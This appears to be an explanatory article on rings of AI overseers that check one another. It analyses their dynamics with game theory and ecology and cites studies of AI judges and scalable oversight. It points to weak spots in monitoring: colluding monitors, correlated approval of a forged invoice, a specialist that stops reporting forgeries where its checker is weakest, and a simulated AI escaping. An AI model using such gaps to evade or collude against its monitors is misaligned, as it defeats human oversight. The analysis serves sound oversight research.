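# Does a ring of AI overseers that check one another keep any one of them from dominating?

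## What is a ring of overseers, and what would it mean for one to dominate?

A ring of overseers is a set of AI monitors in which each one checks the next and the last one checks the first. Suppose a company runs a large number of AI agents that write code and pay invoices, and buys three monitors, A, B and C, from three different developers to watch them. Somebody has to watch the monitors too. So the company has A go through a sample of B's verdicts, looking for missed or invented alarms, has B do the same for C, and has C do it for A. None of the three stands at the top and none goes unchecked. ("Monitor" and "overseer" mean the same thing: an AI system that checks another AI system's actions or outputs.)

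The obvious alternative to a ring is a chain of command. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) describes the usual form, in which supervisory agents sit between the human operators and the worker agents, evaluate the workers' outputs, flag anomalies and can suspend the work. A chain always ends in an overseer that no other AI checks, so people have to check it. Another alternative is a panel, whose members all judge the same case and decide by majority. No member is at the top, but the members don't check one another. A third option is for every overseer to check every other, but ten overseers would then need ninety checks, compared with ten in a ring.

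Each member of a ring has exactly one checker, so one bad checker is enough to leave its neighbour unchecked. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that when monitoring is spread among the participants, each one sees only its own part of the conversation and cannot detect a threat that exists only at the level of the whole system, such as collusion. The paper proposes a separate layer of monitors that sees all the traffic, which no member of a ring can do.

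### Why the idea comes up

AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI models as monitors during training, testing and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). Anthropic runs an automated auditing agent as part of its checks before it releases a model, and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built one to investigate 56 models in which they had planted hidden behaviours. The case for using AI monitors rests mostly on speed and scale. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that relying too heavily on human oversight is impractical and defeats the purpose of having agents, but adds that monitoring agents are open to the same risks as the agents they monitor. The monitors therefore need monitoring too, and one way to provide it is a ring of overseers that check one another.

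Mutual checking has happened at least once, between companies rather than models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) published its results for two Claude models beside those for four of its own, but warned against exact comparisons because each laboratory had better access to its own systems and knew them better. Any mutual check between rivals will have the same problem. This was the smallest possible ring, with two members, and people chose the tests and read the results.

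Proposals to have AIs check one another are much older than that. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who suggested in 1988 that "AI systems can control AI systems", and builds a programme on this idea. The chapter proposes a framework in which the joint activity of many AIs with different goals holds each of them in check, instead of trying to build one supremely powerful AI with the right values. Its model is the US Constitution, which gives each official the least power the job needs and deliberately sets institutions against one another. The chapter accepts that the result is slower in order to avoid the worst outcomes. It offers a general principle and does not specify who should check whom. Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI*, makes a similar case for rivalry among AIs, but adds that the most capable AIs must have incentives to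 become separate individuals, since otherwise there would be no rivals.

*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a reply to the Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future*, objects that AIs might check one another properly and still act towards humans as an unchecked government. A ring limits what its members can do to each other, but whether it protects the people outside it depends on what the members check for. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* expects that advanced AIs would simply collude, while Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* denies this.

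*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) makes a more exact proposal. It defines an agent as responsible for a harm if, at some point on the way to it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. A decision procedure has "peer k-oversight" if at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. In the paper's example, six factories stand around three lakes. Each factory must dump one load of pollutant into one of two lakes, and four loads kill the fish in a lake. Four factories can reach each lake, two among the first three to act and two among the last three. If a single AI decides for all six factories, only that AI can prevent a disaster. In another arrangement, three AIs each decide for two factories, one early and one late. If each lake holds one load after the first three factories act, no lake can reach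 four. Otherwise, one lake holds two loads, and only that lake is in danger. Two of the remaining factories can reach it, and different AIs control them, so either AI can save the fish by dumping elsewhere. One rogue AI therefore cannot cause the harm as long as the other acts to stop it.

Mohsen and Naumov also prove that wherever k-oversight is possible, k agents are enough to provide it. In the lake example, two AIs would do as well as three if the factories were divided between them in the right way. Agents in their model oversee by being able to avert a harm, which is a stronger power than reading a neighbour's verdicts. The guarantee depends on the agents' willingness to use that power.

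### Fixed rings and replacement rings

People who talk about AIs keeping each other in check often run two different arrangements together.

In a *fixed ring*, A, B and C always hold one seat each. If A's check on B raises a flag, someone outside the ring decides what to do about it, and the seats stay the same. The main question is whether the pattern of flags is enough to identify the faulty member, since a faulty member may also raise false flags. The theory of mutual testing among possibly faulty units deals with this problem.

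In a *replacement ring*, the checks change which overseers the company keeps. Suppose the company runs a thousand copies of its monitors. When A keeps catching B's mistakes, the company retires some copies of B and starts more copies of A. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes a version in which some AIs supervise others and even rewrite them, and a thorough enough rewrite amounts to a replacement. Ecology is relevant to these rings because ecologists have long studied populations in which the winner of an encounter takes the loser's place.

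Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, asks whether the future holds one dominant AI or many of roughly equal power. He makes a related distinction, suggesting that a handful of distinct AIs calls for direct game theory and a very large number calls for the population tools of economics and evolution, with a sliding scale in between. He also imagines AIs copying themselves up to the limit of the available energy and then undergoing strong selection, and he calls the whole exercise highly speculative. A milder change is already plausible. *Indirect tipping* (2026) notes that the adoption of newly released models could change the mix of AI agents on platforms where they interact, such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

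This distinction affects which evidence is relevant. A theorem about species in a cycle covers how shares change but not whether A's flag against B was correct, while a theorem about locating faults covers the flag but not the shares. There seems to be no published experiment on a closed ring of AI overseers of either kind, so any conclusion about one must be inferred from these related subjects and from measurements of AI monitors in other arrangements.

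### Shares, cycles and domination

The standard model of a replacement ring is rock-paper-scissors. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock, so no ranking from strongest to weakest fits all three. Competition like this is *intransitive*, or cyclic. Competition is *transitive* when a single ranking does fit, and the top-ranked competitor is then an obvious candidate to take over. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the game has been used to explain how species of unequal competitive strength coexist. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) reports that such cycles in artificial evolution can trap a search in endless oscillation, but can also preserve variety and keep the search from concentrating on one strategy too early.

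An operator can arrange the checks in a circle, but that does not mean each overseer will beat the one it checks. If A is assigned to check B but is a poor monitor, it will catch little of what B does wrong.

A member's *share* is the fraction of all running overseers that belong to it, where a member is one kind of overseer with any number of copies. Take 500 copies of A, 300 of B and 200 of C, which gives shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Assume that the population is *well-mixed*, meaning that any copy may meet any other, so the chance of meeting a B is just B's share. Score one point for a win, minus one for a loss and nothing for meeting one's own kind, and let A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. A copy of A then earns 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 on average. A copy of B earns 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and a copy of C earns 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The *replicator equation* turns these payoffs into growth:

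$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

In this formula $x_i$ is a member's share, $f_i$ is its payoff and $\bar f$ is the population's average payoff, which in this game is always zero. At this moment A is growing at 10 per cent per unit of time, C is growing at 20 per cent, and B is shrinking at 30 per cent. A is the largest member and still growing, but C, which beats A, is growing twice as fast, and A has fewer and fewer copies of B to beat. *Trust or Check?* (2026) applies a version of the equation for several populations to users' trust in AI systems, with the usual assumption that each population is infinitely large. That assumption is only approximately true for a company with a thousand monitors, and three monitors are far too few for it to hold even approximately.

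Domination can be defined in terms of each member's share. *Permanent domination* means that one member holds the entire share and nothing brings the others back. *Temporary domination* means that one member holds nearly everything for a time, while the others survive in small numbers and later recover. *Coexistence* means that every member keeps a share above zero in the long run.

Coexistence is compatible with temporary domination. If A holds 98 per cent of the share this year, C next year and B the year after, all three coexist by the definition, but on any given day one developer's monitor does almost all of the overseeing. The long-run average is therefore little reassurance to someone worried about a hidden flaw in A. In a fixed ring, each member's share stays at one third, so domination in this sense cannot occur. The danger there is that a member goes unchecked in practice because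 its checker is broken or ignores what it does.

### From species to overseers

To apply results from ecology to AI overseers, we have to match the terms used for each. *Different Forms of Imbalance in Strongly Playable Discrete Games I* (2025) matches the ecological terms to mathematical ones. Each group in an ecosystem corresponds to a move in the game, each arrow shows which group benefits from the other's growth, and the population's make-up corresponds to a mixed strategy, a rule for choosing among the moves with set probabilities. The table gives the remaining matches.

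| In ecology | In a ring of AI overseers | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Species | A member: one model or design of overseer | Developers can carry weights or methods from one member to another |
| Individual | One running copy | Operators can delete, restart and duplicate copies at will |
| Beating | A's check on B leads to a copy of A in B's place | A check alone produces only a report |
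| Reproduction | Operators start another copy | Price, contracts and policy count as well as results |
| Mobility | The rate at which copies change the neighbours they check | Software can pair any two copies at once, so distance means little |
| Extinction | No copy of the member is running | Operators can restart the member from stored weights |

The weakest entry is "beating". When one species crowds out another, it takes the other's place in the same event. When A flags B, a person or a rule has to believe the flag and then choose what to install, which may not be a new copy of A. The company might repair B. It might install C, which would reverse the arithmetic above, or buy a fourth monitor that outperforms all three. *Rock, Paper, Scissors, ... Dynamite* (2026) studies what happens to the game when someone adds a more capable move of that sort. The company might also rule that no member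 may exceed 40 per cent of the total. Competing species have no such rule, and an operator who enforced one would have prevented domination without any help from the ring.

Members may not stay distinct either. Beren compares AIs sharing weights to bacteria passing genes to one another, and expects that this could make a population more uniform. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) notes how hard it is to say what counts as one agent when agents can disappear, come back, multiply and create proxies. Overseers can also learn, unlike the species in these models. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* trained populations of learners on rock-paper-scissors. Simple learners, which improved their own play without modelling anyone else's, split into three equal groups, each playing a different move almost every time. Learners that took account of how their opponents would learn all settled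 on the same random mixture of the three moves, so the three types disappeared without any one beating the others.

For these reasons, an ecological result applies to overseers only after someone has stated the payoffs and the replacement rule. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls evolutionary game theory a limited analogy for its own subject for the same reason, and adds that stability within a fixed game does not establish robustness when the game changes. Each new model release may change the game.

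Even a ring that keeps all its members for ever may oversee badly. A member's share measures how many copies of it there are, not how many bad actions those copies catch. Three poor monitors can coexist indefinitely, and a single good one that has driven out the rest might catch more. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that a closed loop of models certifying models loses the independence that makes a check informative. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) gives a simple example of how that can happen. An AI agent proposes to pay a supplier's invoice, and three strong models judge the payment by reading the invoice e-mail. An attacker has forged the e-mail to include their own bank account, and all three models approve. Arranging the three in a ring would not have helped, because A would have compared B's verdict with the same forged e-mail and found nothing wrong.

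## Do contests between AI systems, or between species, form cycles at all?

The arithmetic of the replacement ring was based on the assumption that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Most contests don't work that way. In chess, a grandmaster beats a club player, the club player beats a beginner, and we expect the grandmaster to beat the beginner too. If overseers are like chess players, one of the three is the best, and the member that checks it isn't capable enough for the job. A company that keeps replacing losers with copies of winners should then expect to end up with one kind of monitor.

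### Splitting results into a ranking and a cycle

Real contests usually mix the two patterns. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that any table of pairwise results is the sum of a ranking part and a cyclic part. To make the table, take the rate at which one player beats another and subtract 50 per cent. A positive score is then an advantage, and B's score against A is A's score against B with the sign reversed. In the ranking part every player has a rating, and the score in any match is the difference between two ratings. In the cyclic part each player's scores against all the others add up to zero, so losses elsewhere cancel its wins. In symbols, the score of player $i$ against player $j$ is

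$$s_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + c_{ij}$$

where $r$ is a rating and $c$ is the cyclic part. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proves that there is only one way to make the split and gives the recipe. A player's rating is its average score against everybody, itself included, and the cyclic part is whatever the ratings leave unexplained.

Suppose A beats B in 70 per cent of their contests, B beats C in 61 per cent and C beats A in 55 per cent. In percentage points above or below 50, A scores +20 against B, −5 against C and 0 against itself, so its average rating is 15/3 = +5. The same calculation gives −3 for B and −2 for C.

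| Match | Win rate | Score | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70% | +20 | +8 | +12 |
| B against C | 61% | +11 | −1 | +12 |
| C against A | 55% | +5 | −7 | +12 |

By the ratings alone, C should lose to A by 7 points, but the cyclic part adds 12 points in C's favour, so C wins. If C instead beat A in only 31 per cent of their contests, and the other results stayed the same, the ratings of A, B and C would become +13, −3 and −10, and the cyclic part would shrink to 4. Some cyclic part would remain, but neither B nor C would beat A more often than not. Three players form a ring only if the cyclic part is larger than every gap in ratings that runs against it, which is a much stricter condition than having some cyclic part.

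Ratings can also put the wrong player on top. Most leaderboards use the logarithm of the odds of winning instead of the raw win rate, and Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that one set of ratings fits exactly only when these log-odds add up to zero around every loop. In Xing's example, A beats both B and C about 60 per cent of the time, while B beats C about 88 per cent of the time. The fitted ratings put B first because its large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. No set of ratings can reproduce these win rates exactly, even though the wins form no cycle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) treats this as the normal case, stating in its subtitle that real-world games are transitive but not additive.

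The opposite mistake is to see a ranking where there is none. Luo and Liu (2026), in *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, point out that a ranking can be fitted to any connected set of comparisons, even one produced by coin flips. Their test measures how often a ranking would fit equally well if results were reversed at random. In one of their examples, with sixteen comparisons among five items, the ranking accounts for 86 per cent of the variation, and only 28 of the 65,536 possible patterns of reversal fit a ranking as well. When they reverse some of the results, the ranking accounts for 6 per cent and about nine in ten patterns fit as well, but the method still returns an order with a winner and a loser. A league table of monitors is therefore no evidence that one of them is the best. The operator needs the whole table of pairwise results, and even that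 covers only the monitors tested; Balduzzi and colleagues note that somebody who has seen only rock play paper will think paper is the better move.

### Cycles and skill

Some years before anyone measured cycles in language models, researchers at DeepMind looked for them in nine ordinary games, including tic-tac-toe, Go on a small board and StarCraft II (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020, *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*). For most of the games, they made about a thousand artificial players by running search programs at different depths, including some that tried to lose. They worked out the result of every pairing and sorted the players into layers. The top layer contains the players that make up a mixed strategy that at least breaks even against every opponent. They removed that layer, found the same kind of mixture among the remaining players, and repeated the process until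 none were left. If a layer has only one player, that player is the undisputed best among those remaining, while a wide layer contains many styles of play, each of which beats some of the others and loses to some.

The layers formed the shape of a spinning top, narrow at the lowest skill levels, widest in the middle and narrow again near the highest. Very strong players differ mainly in skill, while middling players have styles that exploit one another. Two later studies found the same shape in games between people. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, drew on more than a billion online chess games and found that cycles were most common among players of middling rating, roughly where most players are, and less common at higher ratings. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

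Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that Go contains a cycle at least $2^{1000}$ players long, but the construction is artificial. Each player uses its first moves to signal an identity number, and both players then look up which of them is supposed to win and play to that result. In a game with enough moves for signalling, players that are not trying to win can produce any pattern of wins and losses, including a ring.

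Some games don't have the spinning-top shape. In Blotto, two players each divide a fixed number of soldiers among several battlefields. The layers keep getting wider as skill increases, because every division of the soldiers loses to some other division. It isn't clear which kind of game oversight resembles. If it is like chess, any cycles among today's monitors should fade as the monitors improve. But a monitor with limited time has to choose which kinds of fault to look for, which is rather like choosing where to send soldiers in Blotto.

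### Cycles in the verdicts of AI judges

*SocialGrid* (2026) sets language-model agents against each other in a game with hidden impostors and reports the win rate for every pair. Larger models generally won, and GPT-OSS-120B won most consistently and ranked first. Two smaller models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma3-27B, sometimes beat larger rivals. A cycle requires at least one lower-ranked player to beat a higher-ranked one, but most such upsets don't create a cycle.

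Most of the evidence on cycles in AI concerns the preferences of a single model acting as a judge, not contests between systems. The judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Three answers require three comparisons, which have eight possible sets of verdicts. Two of those sets form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so a judge that chose at random would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time.

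In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models judge answers from three other models at a time, showing each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo gave cyclic verdicts on 4 per cent of instructions when the three models were far apart in quality and on 8.5 per cent when all three were close. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo gave them on 21 to 23 per cent regardless of the gap in quality, not much less often than coin flips would. Part of this came from a preference for answers in a particular position. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions to compare 20 models overall, no cycles remained.

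Even when few triples are cyclic, many documents can have at least one cycle. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, asked four models to compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, only 0.8 to 4.1 per cent of triples were cyclic, depending on the judge. But eight summaries make 56 triples, and between a third and two thirds of the documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the quality it was judging. For one document, 30 per cent of a judge's triples were cyclic. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, report a far higher figure of 68 per cent for the model Qwen2.5-Max, but that is the share of answers that belong to any cyclic group, which can be nearly all of them if there is one long loop. *ELSPR* also counts a tie as a link in both directions.

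*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested the usual explanation for inconsistent choices, noise around a single underlying order, on seven open-weight models. Each model compared every pair among 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas, 50 American cities (by population) and 50 isotopes (by half-life), with varied wording and order of presentation. If one noisy order lay behind the answers, a model that usually picks A over B and B over C would pick A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. In nearly every combination of model and task, the models broke this rule more often than any single noisy order allows.

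A mixture of several consistent orders often predicted the models' unseen choices better. This is an old idea from voting theory, where three voters can each have a consistent ranking while the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A model trained on the writing of millions of people may likewise use one ranking for one answer and a different ranking for the next. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for instance, placed Denver third by population in two of its orders and 41st in the main one. The account is plausible but not settled, since Chawla and colleagues can't distinguish several orders from errors correlated across items, and some models needed only one order on most tasks.

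A ring of overseers needs three systems, each of which beats the next, so a single judge with inconsistent preferences among three options doesn't amount to one. The judge's cycles could still matter if a company used it to decide which monitors to keep. The company might replace B with A, C with B and then A with C, and each monitor's share would rise and fall in turn although none had any real advantage. The averages that Xu and colleagues found make this unlikely if the company bases each decision on many cases. It would be more likely if the company used a weak judge and decided on one case at a time.

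### Overseers of unequal skill

The closest measurements of overseers in contest with the systems they oversee come from Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to catch or stop the other, and gave each model two ratings per game, one for how well it oversees ($E_G$) and one for how well it gets past an overseer ($E_H$). The ratings predict the overseer's chance of winning by the formula used in chess:

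$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal, and one time in eleven when it is 400 points behind. Engels and colleagues then plotted both ratings against the model's general skill, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight succeeds when the overseen system's general skill is 400 points above the overseer's.

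| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap | Role that gains more from general skill |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia (find the hidden killer in a group) | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Debate (judge which debater is right) | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code (spot sabotage in a program) | 10.0% | Overseen |
| Wargames (stop a simulated AI from escaping) | 9.4% | Overseer |

The figure for Debate is worse than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. All four estimates also let the weak overseer work through a chain of intermediate models, each checking a slightly stronger one, with whatever number of steps works best. In a ring, the weak member has to check the strong one directly, and on the same fitted lines it can't do better than these figures. The models date from early 2025 or before and were playing assigned roles, so the exact percentages matter less than how quickly success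 falls as the gap grows.

A ring of unequal members can't avoid such a gap, because someone has to check the strongest member and everyone else is weaker. The operator can only choose whether one check spans the whole gap or several checks divide it. Suppose three members have skills of 400, 200 and 0, and each one's rating equals its general skill both when it checks and when it is checked. If each member checks the next one down, the weakest has to check the strongest and succeeds 9 per cent of the time. If the checks run the other way round, the strongest checks the weakest, the weakest checks the middle one and the middle one checks the strongest. Two members now check a stronger one, but each is only 200 points weaker than the member it checks and succeeds 24 per cent of the time. The second direction gives the strongest member a better checker and the middle one a worse one.

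These ratings also rule out a cycle. If two models meet twice, each overseeing the other once, the formula always gives more expected wins to the model whose two ratings have the higher sum. Because sums can be ranked, the fitting would have removed any cycle in the raw results. The study shows how hard it is to check a much stronger system, but it can't show whether three models of similar skill would beat one another in a circle.

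A fixed ring, where the seats never change, doesn't need such a circle. It only needs each check to work, which is possible even when the systems differ in skill, if the task gives the checker an advantage. If every model is rated 600 points higher as an overseer than at getting past one, an overseer 400 points behind in general skill still wins 76 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for tasks with this sort of built-in advantage. Working checks may not be enough in a replacement ring, because if all three work well but A's works best, A may still gain on both of the others.

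### How common cycles are in nature

Ecologists have looked for cycles among species for decades and have found few in the laboratory. *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities* (Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi, 2026) draws on experiments in which researchers grew stable communities of microbes, then tested the species in pairs. Between 0 and 0.3 per cent of groups of three species formed rock-paper-scissors loops, compared with about 25 per cent if the winners had been random. When one species drove out another, the lower-ranked species won only 1 to 3 per cent of the time.

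Even so, the species lived together. In some of these communities, 60 to 70 per cent of the pairs could not coexist on their own. Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi reproduced this in simulations that started with 80 species and random strengths of competition between them. A species survived beside a stronger competitor because a third species suppressed that competitor. When many species are present, this indirect help is common enough that no cycle is needed, and species in simulated communities with a built-in hierarchy coexisted with few cycles. In very small communities there is little indirect help, and cycles were common and necessary for strong competitors to live together. A company with twenty kinds of monitor might therefore keep many of them without a ring, but a company with three could not rely on that.

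A few cycles in nature are well documented. Among the side-blotched lizards of California, males with orange throats take territory from males with blue throats. Blue-throated males guard their mates closely and keep out yellow-throated males, who in turn slip unnoticed into the large territories of the orange-throated males and mate there. Biologists have also built a ring from three strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. In both cases, the competitors belong to one species and differ in a trait that helps them against one rival and hurts them against another. They are nearly equal overall but have different weaknesses, so the gaps between their ratings are small enough for a cycle to outweigh them.

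### Building a ring on purpose

Three monitors bought from three developers probably won't form a ring, in which each has an advantage over the next, by themselves. If a coin flip decided which monitor in each pair had the advantage, a ring would form only a quarter of the time, and any real difference in quality makes one less likely. An operator who wants a ring therefore needs someone to design it.

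Engineers can build cycles from simpler things. *Intransitive Machines* (2018) describes three shafts, each with a large gear, a small gear and an empty place. The order of these parts shifts by one place from each shaft to the next. When the shafts are joined in pairs, the first turns faster than the second, the second faster than the third, and the third faster than the first. Shifting the order of monitors' specialities in the same way also produces a cycle. Suppose the company compares its monitors on three kinds of fault, and they rank as follows.

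| Kind of fault | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in code | A | B | C |
| Forged documents | B | C | A |
| Invented figures | C | A | B |

A is better than B on code and figures, B is better than C on code and documents, and C is better than A on documents and figures. Each member therefore beats the next on two of the three kinds of fault. The ring holds as long as no single kind of fault carries more than half the weight in the company's decision. If most of the company's losses come from bad code, for example, A beats both B and C.

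The geometry of cyclic games leads to the same requirement. Balduzzi and colleagues describe a game in which each player is a point $(v_1, v_2)$ in a plane and scores $v_1w_2 - v_2w_1$ against a player at $(w_1, w_2)$. Three points spaced evenly around the centre play rock-paper-scissors. *On the Limitations of Elo* proves that the players in this game form cycles only if they surround the centre. If they all lie on one side of it, they can be ranked from best to worst. For monitors, this suggests that differing from one another isn't enough to form a cycle, because three on the same side of the centre still have a best one among them.

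A ring of specialists also has a weakness in each of its checks, because each member's checker is the worst at judging the skill that keeps that member in the ring. B is the best of the three at spotting forged documents, and A, which checks B, is the worst. If B stopped reporting forgeries, through a fault or on purpose, A would be the member least likely to notice. The same is true of C's work on invented figures and A's work on code.

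One developer can upset such a design with a small improvement in one speciality. If a new version of A moves from third place to second on forged documents, passing C but still behind B, A beats each of the others on two counts out of three, and the ring becomes a ranking with A at the top. To preserve the cycle, the operator would have to test every pair again after each release and perhaps turn down a better monitor.

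## If a cycle exists, does it keep every member in play?

Suppose the company builds its ring, so that monitor A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and uses the results to decide how many copies of each to run. Game theorists understand fairly well what happens in very large, well-mixed populations, where chance evens out. The monitors' shares may cycle forever, settle at a balance, or swing so widely that each monitor in turn makes up nearly all the copies. The outcome depends on how the company rewards wins and punishes losses.

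All three outcomes follow from the replicator equation, under which members with above-average payoffs grow.

### Shares that circle

Start with the scoring used earlier, in which a win earns one point and a loss costs one. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the shares of A, B and C, the average payoff is zero and the equation becomes

$$\frac{da}{dt} = a(b-c), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = b(c-a), \qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = c(a-b)$$

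A grows while B, which it beats, is more common than C, which beats it. The shares $a$, $b$ and $c$ have growth rates $b-c$, $c-a$ and $a-b$, which add up to zero. Since the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, the product $abc$ never changes. No share can fall to zero, because the product would then be zero too. If the shares start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the product stays at 0.03, and each share repeatedly rises to about 52 per cent and falls to about 18 per cent.

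The cycle keeps all three members, but it also preserves the company's initial imbalance. If the company begins with 90 per cent A and 5 per cent each of the others, every member in turn reaches 90 per cent and later drops to just under 1 per cent. Nothing pulls the shares back towards one third each, where the product of the three shares has its largest possible value of 1/27. If somebody orders a few hundred extra copies of A, the shares move to a different closed path and stay on it.

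The long-run averages don't show any of this, because each member averages one third on both the mild path and the extreme one. Over a full circuit, A's share ends where it began, so its average growth rate is zero, which means B and C have the same average share. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs, so all three averages are equal.

### Unequal strengths

Real monitors would not beat one another equally fast. Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues (2014), in *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games*, give an example in which A replaces B at a rate of 2, B replaces C at a rate of 1, and C replaces A at a rate of 1.5. The shares stop moving when each member's gains equal its losses:

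- A gains $2b$ and loses $1.5c$, so $2b = 1.5c$.
- B gains $c$ and loses $2a$, so $c = 2a$.
- C gains $1.5a$ and loses $b$, so $b = 1.5a$.

The only shares that satisfy all three conditions are 2/9 for A, 1/3 for B and 4/9 for C. A wins fastest but has the smallest share at the balance point, because it quickly removes B, which would otherwise hold down C, and C beats A. In general, a member's balance share is proportional to how strongly one of the other two beats the other. If the company gave A's catches twice as much weight, it would end up on average with fewer copies of A and more of C.

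If the shares start anywhere else, they circle this balance point. The plain product is no longer constant, but $a \cdot b^{1.5} \cdot c^{2}$ is, and this also keeps every share above zero. If all three members start with equal shares, the shares stay within the following limits.

| Member | Rate at which it replaces the next | Balance share | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 22% | 12% | 35% |
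| B | 1 | 33% | 21% | 47% |
| C | 1.5 | 44% | 31% | 58% |

Geiger, Knebel and Frey (2018), in *Topologically robust zero-sum games and Pfaffian orientation*, explain why this works for any strengths at all. If a zero-sum game has a balance point at which every share is positive, then a certain measure of distance between that point and the current shares never changes:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{x_i}$$

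Here $p_i$ is a member's balance share and $x_i$ is its current share. If $D$ is constant, no $x_i$ can go to zero, because that would make $D$ infinite. Rock-paper-scissors has such a balance point whatever the strengths, so the operator doesn't need to tune them to keep all three members. But the gains and losses must match exactly, which is a fragile condition.

### Wins that count for more than losses

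Mobilia (2009), in *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations*, describes what happens when they don't match. A win still earns one point, but a loss now costs $\epsilon$ points, which may be more or less than one. A little algebra shows how the product of the shares then changes:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln(abc) = (1-\epsilon)\,\bigl[\,1 - 3(ab+bc+ca)\,\bigr]$$

The expression in square brackets is zero when the shares are equal and positive otherwise. So if a member gains more from a win than it loses from a defeat, the product keeps rising until it reaches 1/27, and every member ends up with a one-third share.

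This happens because contests between different members now produce a surplus, which raises the average payoff. A large member mostly meets copies of itself and scores nothing, so it falls behind the average more easily. With the earlier shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, if a loss subtracts half a point, A's growth rate drops from 10 per cent to 4.5 per cent, while C's hardly changes. Near the balance point, each swing is about 70 per cent smaller than the one before.

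A company could produce this effect with a staffing rule. Whenever A catches B in a mistake, the company starts two new copies of A and retires one copy of B, then scales all three members down proportionally to bring the total back to a thousand. If it instead retires two copies of B for each new copy of A, and fills the gap proportionally, a loss removes twice as many copies as a win adds. The sign of the formula then flips, and the product of the shares shrinks towards zero. Both rules reward the winner and punish the loser, and an operator might easily choose one without realising that the first steadies the ring and the second destabilises it.

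### Near-takeovers that last longer each time

Robert May and Warren Leonard found the third outcome in 1975, in a model of three species that compete for the same resources. In their model the total population may vary. For a ring in which A beats B, the equation for A is

$$\frac{dn_A}{dt} = n_A\,(1 - n_A - \beta n_B - \alpha n_C)$$

and the equations for B and C have the same form. Here $n_A$ is the size of A's population, measured so that A on its own would settle at 1. An additional copy of A holds back its own kind by 1, the member that A beats by $\alpha$, and the member that beats A by $\beta$. A cycle requires $\alpha$ to be above 1 and $\beta$ to be below 1.

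According to *Seasonal Forcing in Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Dynamics* (2026), the long-run behaviour depends on $\alpha + \beta$. If the sum is less than 2, the populations settle at equal sizes. If it is exactly 2, they circle as in the zero-sum game. If it is more than 2, rivals hold one another back more on average than they hold back their own kind, and the system moves towards a pattern in which almost everything belongs to A, then to C, then to B, and then to A again. The lead passes to the member that beats the current leader, so it travels round the ring in the opposite direction to the checks.

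We can work out how long each member stays in the lead. Barendregt and Thomas (2021), in *Heteroclinic cycling and extinction in May-Leonard models with demographic stochasticity*, use the values 1.3 and 0.8, which add up to 2.1. While A holds nearly everything, C grows at 20 per cent per unit of time (1 − 0.8) and B shrinks at 30 per cent (1 − 1.3). When C takes over from A, B starts to recover, but it regains ground at only 20 per cent after losing it at 30. B therefore needs one and a half times as long to come back as it spent declining, and C's spell in the lead is one and a half times as long as A's was. In general, each spell is longer than the last by a factor of

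$$\frac{\alpha - 1}{1 - \beta}$$

which is greater than 1 exactly when $\alpha + \beta$ is greater than 2. The same happens in the replicator equation when losses cost more than wins earn, and there the factor is simply $\epsilon$. Under the rule that retires two losers for each new winner, each spell would be twice as long as the one before.

Suppose one unit of time is a week and the first spell lasts ten weeks. With Barendregt and Thomas's values, the next two last about 15 and 23 weeks, and the tenth lasts more than seven years.

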